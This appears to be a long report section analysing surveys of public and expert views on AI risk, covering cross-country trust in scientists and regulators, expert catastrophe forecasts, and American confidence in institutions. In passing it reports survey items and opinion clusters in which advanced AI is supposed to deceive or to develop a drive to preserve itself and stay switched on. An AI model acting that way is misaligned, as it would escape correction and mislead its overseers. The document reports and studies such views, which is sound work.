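If people take their views of AI from scientists, worry about AI should vary with trust in scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports on an online survey of 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. The researchers averaged answers to 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, concern for others and openness into a trust score from 1 to 5. The overall mean was 3.62, and country means ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint of 3. People rated scientists' competence (4.02) more highly than their integrity (3.58) or openness (3.33).

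The table shows these scores beside Pew's figures for the most and least worried countries. The fourth column is the share of people with at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | More concerned | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust in scientists (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 44% | 3.86 |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 37% | 3.38 |
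| Australia | 49% | 13% | 65% | 3.91 |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 36% | 3.78 |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 22% | 3.39 |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 46% | 3.98 |
| Israel | 21% | 29% | 72% | 3.36 |
| India | 19% | 16% | 89% | 4.26 |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 55% | 3.43 |

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a country's trust in scientists has almost no relationship with its worry about AI (the correlation is -0.03). Italians and South Koreans have about equally low trust in scientists, but Italians are three times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

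This is weak evidence. The 12 questions measured the same broad components of trust in every country, but the researchers could not establish that a given score means the same level of trust in each. The two surveys were also about two years apart, and many people in 2023 had probably never heard a scientist talk about AI.

Trust in regulators is more clearly related to worry. Countries where people have more trust in their own country to regulate AI tend to be less concerned about AI. The correlation is -0.51, although with only 25 countries the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.15 to -0.75. Trust in the United States to regulate AI has a similar correlation with concern in the other 24 countries (-0.58). Many of the leading AI companies are American, so we would expect this pattern if AI frightens people who distrust whoever controls it. But someone who thinks AI is harmless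 will also think it is easy to regulate, so lack of worry may cause the trust.

### Why country averages can mislead

A pattern between countries need not hold for the people who live in them. Suppose that 80% of people in one country trust their government and 20% of people in another do. These figures are invented:

| | Trust the government | Worried, among those who trust | Worried, among those who don't | Worried overall |
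|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 22% | 12% | 20% |
| Country B | 20% | 58% | 48% | 50% |

The more trusting country is much less worried, but within each country, trusting people worry more than distrustful people. Something else, such as news coverage, makes everyone in country B more worried. Inferring from the last column that trust calms people is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

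Pew's data can partly test whether trust in regulators explains differences in concern between countries, because the same people answered both questions everywhere except the US. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. Pew's figures imply that in Australia about 41% of people with this trust are mainly concerned, compared with 63% of everyone else. In South Korea the figures are about 12% and 21%. South Koreans who lack this trust are therefore only about half as likely to be mainly concerned as Australians who have it, a difference that trust in regulators cannot explain.

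India had the highest trust in Pew's survey and almost the lowest concern. But it is not one of the 19 countries where people excited about AI were clearly more trusting, and neither are Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Perhaps so few Indians distrust their country on AI that Pew had little to compare. India's national averages don't show how trusting and distrustful Indians differ.

A relationship that exists among individuals can disappear when countries are compared. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But countries where more people have heard a lot about AI are not more excited overall (the correlation is about -0.1). Trust in scientists and worry about AI could therefore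 be strongly linked among individuals even though they are not linked across countries.

### Other explanations for the differences

A country's political system may affect how its people view AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more, trusted it more and thought it more trustworthy. The democracy score alone accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries.

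Much of this relationship overlaps with other differences between countries. After Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for sex, age, education, national income and AI literacy, it shrank by 60% to 75%, depending on the measure, and for trust in AI it was too weak to distinguish from zero. For acceptance and trustworthiness, a country five points higher on the democracy scale scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale, a small difference. These estimates are also fragile because the analysis used 11 predictors for only 47 countries. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results show correlation, not cause, and that the national online panels used for the survey may differ in who they include.

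They suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions may be more willing to accept unexplained decisions from a machine. Censorship is another possible explanation, since people may hide their doubts from pollsters, or have fewer doubts because the media carry less criticism. Pollsters also avoid some subjects, and Edelman did not ask people in China whether government leaders tell the truth about AI. But Kiss and Rosa-García still found the relationship after excluding China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Censorship also cannot explain why Americans are so much more worried than South Koreans.

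National income explains only part of the difference in opinion between countries. Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in emerging economies view AI more favourably, and that democracy scores account for 35% to 40% of that difference. But concern is fairly low in South Korea, Israel, Japan and Germany, which are rich, and very high in Brazil, which is poorer. Language may matter more than income, possibly because alarming news travels more easily between countries that share one. Pew found above-median concern in all four of the rich, mainly English-speaking countries it surveyed. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), which tracks more than 40 countries, finds that distrust of AI brands is strongest in the English-speaking developed world.

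Economic hope is a better candidate for explaining these differences, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Ipsos, the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people expect it to help the economy, but that expectation is itself an opinion about AI, so it can't explain much. Edelman asks more generally whether the next generation will be better off, and only 6% in France and 8% in Germany think so, compared with 53% in India and 65% in Nigeria. In the 20 countries that both Edelman and Pew surveyed, the correlation between this optimism and concern about AI is -0.36, which could be due to chance. Optimism and trust also don't always move together. In China, the share who expected the next generation to be better off fell by 13 points in a year, while average trust in business, government, media and charities rose from 77% to 80%. *Trust in tech companies dropped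 globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies rose in China as well.

People may also be calmer about AI where they use it more. In Edelman's five-country poll, about 60% of employees in China and Brazil used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37% or 38% in Germany, the UK and the US. China and Brazil were also the only two countries where more people embraced AI than rejected it. But the poll's Brazilian sample probably overrepresents people who are online a lot, and Pew's more complete sample of Brazilians was very worried about AI.

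Religion seems more relevant to beliefs about machine sentience than to beliefs about AI risk. Agnew suggests that religious or cultural worldviews lie behind scepticism about AI consciousness, which fits the near-unanimous denial in Arabic-speaking regions. People can think that only God can give something a mind and still trust scientists. In the 68-country study, religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average, and the relationship was positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia.

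People in different countries use rating scales differently. Edelman asked how far people trusted various groups to tell the truth about generative AI, on a nine-point scale where the top four answers counted as trust. In China, between 83% and 88% of people trusted each group on the list, from friends and family to company chief executives. Chinese people may trust all these groups about equally, or they may tend to give high ratings whatever the question. A habit of giving high ratings would also raise China's scores for trust in AI and in institutions, and so create a correlation between them. Comparing ratings from the same country mostly removes this problem. In the US, for example, 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers, 27% trusted chief executives and 24% trusted government leaders.

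## Expert forecasts of AI risk compared with public views

Anyone who wants to adopt the experts' view of AI risk has to decide who counts as an expert. Researchers have surveyed AI conference speakers, specialists in AI's dangers, and forecasters with good records. Most expect AI to change society a great deal, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

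### Conference speakers and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 members of Pew Research Center's panel and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. Pew counted as experts people living in the United States who worked on something related to AI and had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, to the AI in Finance Summit New York, and several dealt with ethics or government. Pew emailed 7,933 people to recruit the experts, and about 13% completed the survey. No official count of AI experts exists, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, which represent only the people who replied.

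The table also includes results from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same study.

| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
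| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Some of these gaps don't reflect disagreement. People who build AI are more likely than cashiers to gain from it, so experts and the public could both be right about their own prospects, even though 76% of experts and only 24% of the public expect to benefit. The last row is closer to a disagreement about risk, since 46% of experts thought major harm to humans unlikely, compared with 18% of the public.

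Experts were more pessimistic than the public on some questions. Most experts (62%) expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and 38% expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23%. Experts were more likely to think AI would harm elections (61% compared with 50%). The two groups were about equally worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about biased decisions (55% each).

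Experts and the public also largely agreed about the institutions in charge of AI. In both groups, more than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried that the government would regulate AI too little. Among experts, 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Similarly, 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Distrust of AI companies is therefore consistent with the majority view of these experts, even though they were more hopeful than the public about work and medicine.

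Experts' views varied by employer, mostly about companies. Of those at universities, 60% lacked confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. The two groups were much closer on AI's overall effect on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of business experts expected to be positive.

Sex made a bigger difference to optimism. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. These figures imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been optimists instead of 56%, still three times the public's share.

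### Specialists in AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who study or manage harm from AI. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or heard about it through professional networks. The final panel had 272 people from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

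The expert forecasts come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk but gave probabilities only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030.

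These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% |
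| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12% each, and no risk fell below 5%.

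These numbers are high partly because catastrophe was defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. A wave of computer crime that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

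The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated the risks in their own specialities. When everyone chose three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns, their answers varied much more. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. The public ranked a similar danger first in the October Ipsos poll, where 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

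### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly machine-learning researchers. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field found that respondents' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

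The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI that outdoes the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
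| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers' answers differed. But the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since each average is a whole number divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the study. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, so the other groups may not be typical of their professions either.

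In Field's survey of experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic AI risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. The same experts could seem dismissive or worried, depending on which figure a journalist reported.

Field suggests that sceptics may simply not know the safety literature. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Reading a short article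 on AI risk during the survey barely changed respondents' opinions.

Field also cites a much larger survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, which makes them as worried as many of the risk specialists.

### The same questions for experts, forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey to compare experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its expert group is broader than Pew's or Saeri's. The 277 experts in the second survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

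The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey includes forecasts for a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest software task that an AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
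|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public expected slower progress than experts did but was still less hopeful about the results. It also expected AI to be less important by 2040, giving it an average of 7.25, compared with 8.06 from experts, on a ten-point scale of technologies where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The public's greater pessimism therefore doesn't come from expecting more powerful machines than experts do. People may expect the gains to go to others, or distrust those who will control the technology, but we can't tell which from these answers.

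However, the panel's public respondents were unusually optimistic. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the panel's public. The share of optimistic experts was almost the same in both studies, at 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% in the panel. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between the two public samples, but people willing to answer long surveys about the future of AI are also likely to be more interested in it than most. The true gap between experts and the public is probably closer to Pew's 39 points than to the panel's 15.

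Some of the panel's forecasts are predictions about what the panel itself will think. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, and asked panellists to estimate the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. Questions like this help when measurement can't settle the matter, but the answers are easy to misreport. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* say that the institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out an error over a question of this kind.

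### How far apart the estimates of catastrophe are

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey of the same panel, forecasters estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with an estimate from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which it describes as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the deaths of 10% of humanity, so the gap between the two views is larger than the difference between the percentages.

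Other forecasting exercises have found large gaps between experts and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accuracy. In a 2022 tournament summarised in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

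| Who made the estimate | Outcome caused by AI | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
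| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried specialists | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the first two rows, since 10% of humanity is about 800 times one million people. They don't explain the gap between the last two rows, where participants forecast the same event. But the institute chose those participants for their disagreement, so their forecasts show how far apart informed people can be, not how many hold each view.

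The 27% of American voters who told pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction seem more alarmed than almost any of these expert groups. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, their estimate is higher than even the worried specialists'. The 73% who told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a threat to human survival were not estimating its likelihood, and someone who accepted the panel's 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 could reasonably share their concern.

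### Forecasts that have come due

One way to judge forecasts of extinction by 2100 is to check the same forecasters' predictions about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer the specialists' 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Accuracy over three years also may not carry over to the rest of the century.

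More recent forecasts of AI's performance on software tasks soon looked too low. In the April and May 2026 survey, experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

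The wording of a question can make a forecast a poor guide to what people expect of AI. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 3% or less, and a tenth put it at 44.5% or more. Some low forecasts reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's ability. Several people pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which made an official result by 2027 almost impossible.

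Forecasters do not always err in the same direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that forecasters overestimated scores on one benchmark, though it didn't consider the miss reason enough for forecasters as a group to change their views. Underestimating progress also does not imply underestimating danger. Superforecasters now expect faster progress on software tasks than experts do and are more optimistic about AI's effect on the country.

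People can also consult AI itself. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI systems probably match skilled human forecasters on a standard test. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes catastrophe estimates from a group of leading models. These estimates do little to solve the problem of trust, because people would be relying on products of the companies whose risks they want to assess. Human forecasters have interests too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, accuses the institute of leaving out nuance in a summary about AI forecasting.

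### Deferring to divided experts

Deferring to experts is simple when they agree, as most climate scientists do about the cause of warming. Experts disagree about AI risk, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can each name informed people who share their view. A survey that recorded either person as "rejecting the experts" would be measuring which experts the researcher chose, not the respondent's attitude to expertise.

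The average of 20% and 0.12% depends on the method used. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and is often used for quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. Both methods are defensible, but they lead to very different levels of worry. Counting how many people hold each view doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on whether they are conference speakers, risk specialists or superforecasters.

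A listener could instead ask which experts have an interest in the answer. Pew's results suggest that this matters more for some questions than others, since experts' confidence in companies differed greatly by employer, while their general optimism differed only slightly. But risk specialists also have an interest, because their careers depend on AI risk, and they may have chosen those careers because they were already worried. The groups that know most about the danger are therefore the hardest to treat as a neutral sample of opinion.

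Past forecasts give people another reason for doubt, unrelated to resentment of elites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one conducted in 2023. The researchers may have learned from real progress, or they may have followed a long-standing tendency to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. A person who noticed the shift could reasonably give little weight to the next date without thinking anyone was dishonest.

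Pollsters would struggle to tell this doubt from distrust, because under the formula for warnings introduced earlier, both can have the same effect on belief. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the expert is honest and doing her best, but that even good experts can barely tell whether the danger is real (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4, with *c* = 0.5). A warning raises her belief to 13%. Another listener also starts at 10% and thinks that good experts can tell very well (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1), but he distrusts this expert and sees only a 20% chance that she is one of them. The warning raises his belief by the same amount.

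The two listeners should differ on other questions. The first should still trust scientists on vaccines or the climate, where their record is better, and should take AI forecasts more seriously if they start to come true. She should also discount experts' reassurances as much as their warnings. The second, if he resents scientists as a group, should distrust them on most subjects, whatever their record. Probably few people have looked up how past AI forecasts turned out, so although that record is a good reason for doubt, it may not be most doubters' reason. To find out, surveys would need to ask the same people about AI, particular kinds of expert and subjects unrelated to AI.

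## Surveys that measure trust and views of AI together

People who distrust technology companies are more likely to see AI as a risk. People who trust science see more benefit in AI than others do, but about as much risk. Both findings come from surveys that asked the same respondents about institutions and AI, and neither shows that trust changes people's views of AI. The results also depend on which institution the researchers asked about, because Americans trust some institutions far more than others.

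### How much Americans trust each group

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the public's best interests, and counts "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as confidence. Pew's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence in the leaders of technology companies in November 2026. According to a local news report, *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), 4% had a great deal of confidence, 45% had little and 22% had none.

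Scientists are much more trusted. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026), 77% of Americans had confidence in them, down from 87% in April 2020 but about the same as a year earlier. The survey took place in October 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Earth keeps getting hotter* (2026).

Confidence in universities has fallen further. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly* reports that 38% had confidence in higher education in June 2026, down from 42% a year earlier and 57% in 2015. Gallup (2026) asked the same 1,001 people about other institutions. The table compares Gallup's results with Pew's for the most similar groups.

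| Group | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 77% | – |
| Military | 75% | 61% |
| Police | 71% | 45% |
| Journalists (Pew), newspapers (Gallup) | 52% | 17% |
| Higher education | – | 38% |
| Business leaders (Pew), big business (Gallup) | 38% | 17% |
| Technology company leaders (Pew), large technology companies (Gallup) | 33% | 20% |
| Elected officials (Pew), Congress (Gallup) | 32% | 9% |

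Gallup's figures are lower partly because it counts only "a great deal" and "quite a lot" as confidence. For large technology companies, 38% of respondents chose the next category, "some". The 38% for universities therefore doesn't mean they are half as trusted as scientists. Universities rank between the police and newspapers in Gallup's poll, so they would probably score between 52% and 71% on Pew's scale, still below scientists.

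Pew describes technology leaders as less trusted than the other groups it asked about, but they are effectively tied with elected officials. They trail business leaders by five points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Pew asked about technology leaders and business leaders on separate, randomly assigned versions of the survey, so people seem to trust executives a little less when the question mentions technology.

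About as many Americans distrust technology companies in general as distrust their handling of AI. Two thirds have little or no confidence in technology leaders, and in Pew's earlier 2026 survey 59% lacked confidence in how companies handle AI.

Young adults are especially distrustful. In Gallup's poll, 56% of people under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of people aged 55 and over. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, which asked whether they trusted particular executives to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each executive, ranging from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company.

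About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, compared with about 70% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei has warned repeatedly about the dangers of AI, and Zuckerberg has dismissed fears of an AI takeover, so warning the public does not seem to earn an executive much trust among young people. Fame may also have affected the ranking. The shares who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100%, so people who had never heard of an executive apparently still had to choose an answer.

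### Why party matters

Democrats and Republicans trust different institutions. In the table, Gallup's party figures leave out independents who lean towards a party, unlike Pew's.

| Share with confidence in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists (Pew) | 90% | 65% |
| Higher education (Gallup) | 50% | 23% |
| Large technology companies (Gallup) | 13% | 29% |
| The presidency (Gallup) | 4% | 74% |

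If scientists give the warnings about AI while companies and the president control it, people who trust scientists but distrust those in control should worry most. Democrats fit that description much better than Republicans, and they are now the more worried party. A single question about trust in "institutions" would miss this pattern because it doesn't measure trust in each group separately.

Trust in scientists can't explain why Democrats became the more worried party. Pew found that the partisan gap in confidence in scientists has been about the same in every survey since 2021, and Republicans were more worried about AI until 2024. Trust in whoever controls AI is a more plausible explanation, since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. But cues from party leaders could also explain the change, and trust in the presidency depends so heavily on party that polls can hardly separate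 the two explanations.

Women also trust technology companies less than men do, and they worry more about AI. Gallup found that 12% of women and 26% of men had confidence in the companies. The link between low trust and worry is less consistent across age groups. Young adults trust the companies least and are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but people over 65 are the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

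### Whether trust and worry change together

If falling trust in technology companies made people worry about AI, worry should have risen at around the same time as trust fell. The table compares Gallup's trust figures with the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Confident in large technology companies | Confident in higher education | More concerned than excited about AI |
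|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29% | – | 37% |
| 2022 | 26% | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 26% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 27% | 36% | 51% |
| 2025 | 24% | 42% | 50% |
| 2026 | 20% | 38% | 52% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, while confidence in large technology companies stayed at 26%. Between 2024 and 2026, confidence in the companies fell by 7 points, while concern about AI barely changed. Confidence in universities rose and then fell in that period, with no matching change in concern.

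Pew's question may have missed some growth in worry, and answers to Gallup's own question on AI fit the theory better for the past year. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, while confidence in the companies fell from 24% to 20%. But the drop in confidence is small enough to be chance, and in the previous two years, belief in harm fell by 9 points without a rise in confidence.

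These trends are evidence against the simple explanation that distrust of technology companies caused the jump in worry in 2023. Only a survey that asks each person about both attitudes can show whether the same people hold them.

### Trust in science

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a web survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. The researchers divided respondents into three groups by what they call the cultural authority of science. This measure combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. The table shows how each group answered questions about AI. "Highly" covers the top two of five answers.

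| Share who | Low authority of science | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI will be highly beneficial for society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Think AI will be highly risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| Support research that involves AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
| Support federal funding for it | 32.0% | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Support industry funding for it | 42.0% | 49.6% | 64.5% |

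Eom and colleagues found that people who give science high authority were twice as likely as people who give it low authority to expect large benefits from AI, a gap of 18.6 percentage points. The gap on risk was 4.5 points, which could be due to chance if each group is about a third of the sample, though they don't report group sizes. Perceived risk also didn't rise or fall steadily with trust, since the middle group saw the least risk.

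People with the most trust in science don't see the most risk from AI, as they should if people simply deferred to scientists who warn about it. This is weak evidence against deference, because scientists also promote AI, and a deferential person could hear either message. The measure of trust also includes confidence that technology benefits society, which should make people less worried about AI whatever they think of scientists. If trust in scientists raises worry, the two effects could cancel out and leave no link between the combined measure and perceived risk.

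The same overlap weakens the finding on benefits. Someone who thinks science and technology generally improve life will naturally think the same of AI, which is closer to one opinion stated twice than to one attitude affecting another. Support for industry funding fits this interpretation, since it is 22.5 points higher in the high-authority group even though the money comes from companies and not from the scientific bodies that the group trusts.

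Eom and colleagues did not adjust for background. No single characteristic in their tables could by itself produce the 18.6-point gap on benefits between the trust groups, though several together might. The share expecting large benefits was 27.8% among college graduates and 20.8% among people with no education beyond high school. If trust in science had no effect and only reflected education, the trust groups could therefore differ by at most 7 points. The widest gap for any other characteristic was 10.5 points, between people aged 26 to 35 and those over 65.

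In its survey on higher education, Gallup asked whether AI would make college degrees more or less important over the next five years, and the answers were more strongly linked to trust. Of those with confidence in higher education, 32% expected degrees to become less important, compared with 64% of those without it and 46% of all respondents. These figures are consistent only if "without confidence" means the quarter of Americans who had very little or none. In that case, about 48% of the people in the middle expected degrees to become less important.

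Gallup's respondents were probably judging universities more than AI. Someone who thinks colleges teach little of use will expect employers to stop caring about degrees once machines can do the work. Views of AI may also affect trust in institutions. For the first time, some of the people who lacked confidence in higher education gave AI's disruption of education and work as a reason. Only 2% did so, but their answers are direct evidence of such an effect.

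### Trust in companies and governments

The largest study of trust and AI risk among individuals is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated AI from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). They also rated their confidence in their government and in technology companies from 1 to 7.

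People with more confidence in technology companies saw less risk in AI (a correlation of -0.37). The correlation with confidence in government was weaker, at -0.26. Confidence in companies could by itself account for about 14% of the variation in perceived risk, and confidence in government for about 7% (the squares of the correlations). Most of the differences between people therefore come from something else.

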